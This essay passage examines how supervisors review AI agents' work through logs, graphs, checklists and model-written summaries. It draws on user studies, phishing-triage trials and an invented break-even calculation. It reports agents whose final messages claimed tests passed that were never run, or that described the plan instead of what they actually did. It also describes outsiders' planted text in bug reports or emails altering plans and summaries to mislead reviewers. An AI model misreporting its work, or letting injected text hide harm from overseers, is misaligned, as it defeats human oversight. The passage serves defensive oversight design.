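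If people do examine plans more closely, that is a problem for these defences, because a plan is model-written text. A plan written before the agent reads any bug reports can't repeat a stranger's claims, but it also can't cover what the agent finds later. If the agent writes the plan after reading report 412, the reporter's account of the failed build can end up in the plan, and approving the plan is the step the maintainer takes most seriously.

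### What people learn from logs, graphs and summaries

Even without an attack, an agent's summary covers only a small part of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their logs in 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. A second model that saw only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, measured by the types of action it contained.

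A useful summary has to leave out most actions, so which claims it includes matters more than these percentages. About a third of the claims were about outcomes, which logs often can't confirm. In one session the agent reported that all tests passed, although it had searched the test files but never run them. When an agent's actions diverged from its stated plan, its messages also tended to follow the plan instead of the actions. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its message resembled that plan (a rank correlation of 0.55 over 2,327 sessions).

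A supervisor who gives up the model-written summary loses little information about what happened, because ordinary code can produce a fuller record. The supervisor does lose interpretation, such as what the agent was trying to do and whether the result meets the request. Several experiments have tested how well people can work these things out from better-organized records.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge whether an agent had completed its task. In some sessions, participants saw the chat, the agent's progress and its outputs. In others, they could also open a graph of the steps and the data that passed between them. With the graph, they judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions (65%), compared with 7 of 23 (30%) without it. They also correctly answered 82% of the questions about how the agent had worked, compared with 57%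 without the graph.

The graph helped more with some errors than others. In one task, the agent sent two groups of news articles to each other's destinations. Correct judgements rose from 17% to 83% because the mistaken connections were visible in the graph. In another, the agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as a European location. The graph revealed little about that mistake, and correct judgements rose only from 33% to 50%. A template for the triage agent would probably show a new package address as clearly as the graph showed the swapped destinations, but it would probably help little with the reporter's diagnosis.

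Every run that participants judged contained an error, so a person who always answered "wrong" would have scored 100%. The study doesn't measure false alarms. A model also helps build the graphs from the agent's records. Wu and colleagues finalized the graphs in advance and didn't test whether outsiders' text in the records could distort them.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a similar gain for coding agents. Participants answered ten questions about real sessions, covering what had happened, where an error was and what had caused it. They got 95% right with a structured view of the agent's steps and 76% with the ordinary logs, and were faster with the structured view.

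The evidence for condensed explanations is less encouraging. In the final experiment of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people judged an agent's answers to research questions. They used either its ordinary trace, which already includes model-written descriptions, or the same trace with a checklist of the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the checklist and 35 of 48 without it. When they spotted a wrong answer, the checklist cut the average time from 271 to 230 seconds. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the checklist (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.6).

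The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so if the trace falsely claimed that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. The study is too small to establish the size of the effect, but it shows how a tidy report can make an agent's mistake look like a completed check. An outsider who altered a summary would want the same result.

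An earlier experiment in the same series compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% when given a text with citations and 65% when given a checklist. The tasks also differed, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A summary of the process can encourage that reasoning by hiding how the agent carried out each step.

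These experiments support arranging records more clearly and show that a supervisor can understand a good deal without the agent's own prose. They don't measure how much understanding a maintainer would lose if a template replaced a good summary, because none of them showed people the same runs as raw traces, as template reports and as model-written summaries.

### Security analysts with a model's verdicts

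Trials with security analysts come closer to measuring what a model's words add. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that uses a model to sort suspicious emails. Each of 167 analysts classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless. One group received them in random order with no help. A second group received them sorted so that those the model had rated malicious came first, and saw the model's verdict and a short explanation for each email. A third group saw the same order without verdicts or explanations, and didn't know that a model was involved.

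In the actual product, analysts review only the emails that the model rates malicious. Bono used the analysts' answers and times to estimate that analysts with the product would identify 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and 17% from the verdicts and explanations. Most of the gain therefore required only a yes/no answer for each email, which structured output can provide. The model's prose accounted for at most 17%, and probably less, because analysts always saw it together with a verdict.

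The trial also included emails for which the researchers had deliberately reversed the model's verdict. They gave each falsely cleared email an explanation that would have suited a harmless one. The analysts got these shares of the emails wrong:

| Email | Model's verdict | Analysts without the model | Analysts with verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
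| Harmless | Harmless | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 17% | 46% |

The second row shows that correct verdicts help a supervisor by cutting false alarms by more than half. The last row is the nearest direct evidence of what an altered summary could do. Analysts who read a false "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails, compared with 17% for those who had no model. Their trust in the model was reasonable, because they had been told that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect.

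Bono concludes that analysts gain little from checking the emails the model has cleared, since they tend to agree with it. This makes sense if the model's errors are rare accidents, but a sender who can influence the verdict can choose which emails the model clears. Analysts in the trial still caught 54% of the emails the model wrongly cleared, and they would catch none if the product hid cleared emails from them. Microsoft also ran the trial on its own product, with a pool of only 93 emails.

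Other trials report gains from AI tools without separating the effects of the tools' individual parts. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that analysts with an AI investigation tool were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate on simulated alerts. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the trial randomly assigned 148 participants, and the tool's maker supported the project but had no influence on the findings. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier Microsoft trial in which 149 novices were 26% faster and 7% more accurate with the company's assistant. Their largest gain, 46%, was in summarising incidents. The survey warns that this was an unblinded test by the vendor.

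These trials give good reason to think that removing models from alert triage would make it slower and less accurate. They don't show what would happen if senders wrote emails or log entries to mislead the assistant. Practitioners seem to recognise the danger. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), they ranked over-reliance on models as a greater concern than invented facts, but many were willing to adopt the models anyway because of competitive pressure.

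Fact-checking offers an analogy for how a model could help supervisors without giving a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check 280 sentences for which a Google DeepMind model was unsure of its own rating. The model was right on 60.5% of them and unaided people on 71.3%. People relied on the model too much when they saw its rating, reasoning and confidence. Seeing only search results and quoted evidence helped them without causing this overreliance. When people with this evidence rated the uncertain sentences and the model rated the rest, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found something similar for questions on which a model was unsure. Seeing the model's two best answers helped people when the model was right and gave them no meaningful gain when it was wrong.

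A triage tool could follow this approach by showing the maintainer the passages that matter and leaving out the severity rating. But nobody had planted misleading text in the fact-checkers' evidence, and a stranger may have written the relevant passage of a bug report to mislead the reader. As Jain and colleagues' participants improved with practice, the evidence also stopped helping them, and the more directive kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

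### Whether people heed a warning

Labels that record where text came from can protect a supervisor only if the supervisor reacts to them. None of the experiments above tested labels that mark which sentences an outsider could have influenced, so the case for such labels depends on evidence about other warnings.

The most useful comparison is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. Two of each programmer's tasks had a planted defect that was hidden, and another two had one that was visible. Automatic checks passed the code with hidden defects and failed the code with visible ones. The instructions stated in advance that the checks covered only basic functions and couldn't guarantee correct code.

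Participants resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent nearly twice as long on the cases they caught as on those they missed, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. The "checks passed" result was true, and participants knew its limits, but many treated it as enough, so a result from fixed code can mislead people too.

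A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Across all task orders, they resolved about the same share whether or not a check had failed beforehand (40% with a failed check and 39% without). The one-in-11 result comes from only six people, so the drop may be much smaller in general.

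This suggests that a permanent warning such as "this summary may contain outsiders' text" would soon lose any effect. Supervisors are more likely to notice a mark that appears only when something unusual happens, such as an outsider's address turning up in a change to the build settings.

People may also notice that information comes from a doubtful source and use it anyway. In the first study of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, one participant saw that the agent had not used the official website for a price comparison, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust the result anyway. This is one person in a laboratory, but the source was visible and the participant understood why it mattered. A designer who needs people to respond to untrusted text in a particular way should have code enforce it, for example by blocking the change until someone has opened the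 original report.

### A break-even calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs a day and its supervisors have five hours to review them. All the numbers in this example are invented. Reading a complete record takes 15 minutes, so the team can read 20 runs, or 2%. If it spots 60% of the problems in those runs, it catches

0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2% of harmful runs

Alternatively, the team can spend 18 seconds on a model-written summary of every run. It spots 40% of the problems when the summary is honest and none when an outsider's text has altered it. If p is the share of harmful runs with an altered summary, the team catches 0.40 × (1 − p). The two methods are equal when

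0.40 × (1 − p) = 0.012, so p = 0.97

Summaries are the better choice unless outsiders have altered nearly all the summaries of harmful runs. The value of p is close to zero if harmful runs are mostly the agent's own mistakes, and much higher if they are mostly attacks, because an outsider who can make the agent do harm may also be able to make it hide the harm. If p matched the rates from the Gray Swan competition, the team would still catch 30% of harmful runs at Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 24%, and 19% at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 53%.

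The result depends more on the reader's attention than it appears to. Someone who reads 1,000 summaries a day may spot fewer than 40% of the problems. If the detection rate fell to 5%, the share that Anthropic's testers caught after 50 prompts, the break-even point would drop to p = 0.76.

Now add an alert from fixed code, such as one for any new package source. Suppose that it covers 30% of harmful runs and that the team acts on half of its alerts. It catches 15% of harmful runs whatever p is, which is more than the summaries catch once p exceeds 0.625. The team can also use both. If they catch problems independently, the combined share is

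1 − 0.85 × (1 − 0.40 × (1 − p))

| Share of harmful runs with an altered summary (p) | Summaries alone | Alert alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 15% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 15% | 24% |
| 0.97 | 1.2% | 15% | 16% |
| 1 | 0% | 15% | 15% |

The combined figures will be lower if the alert and the summaries tend to reveal the same obvious problems. But adding summaries to the alert never does harm in this table, because the calculation assumes that an altered summary is merely useless.

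Bono's analysts suggest otherwise, since a false reassurance made them miss emails that others caught unaided. Suppose an altered summary leads the team to dismiss half of the alerts it would otherwise have acted on. The team then catches 49% of harmful runs with an honest summary and only 7.5% of those with an altered one. Using both becomes worse than using the alert alone when

0.49 × (1 − p) + 0.075 × p < 0.15, so p > 0.82

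The team can avoid this loss by deciding what to do about each alert before anyone opens the summary.
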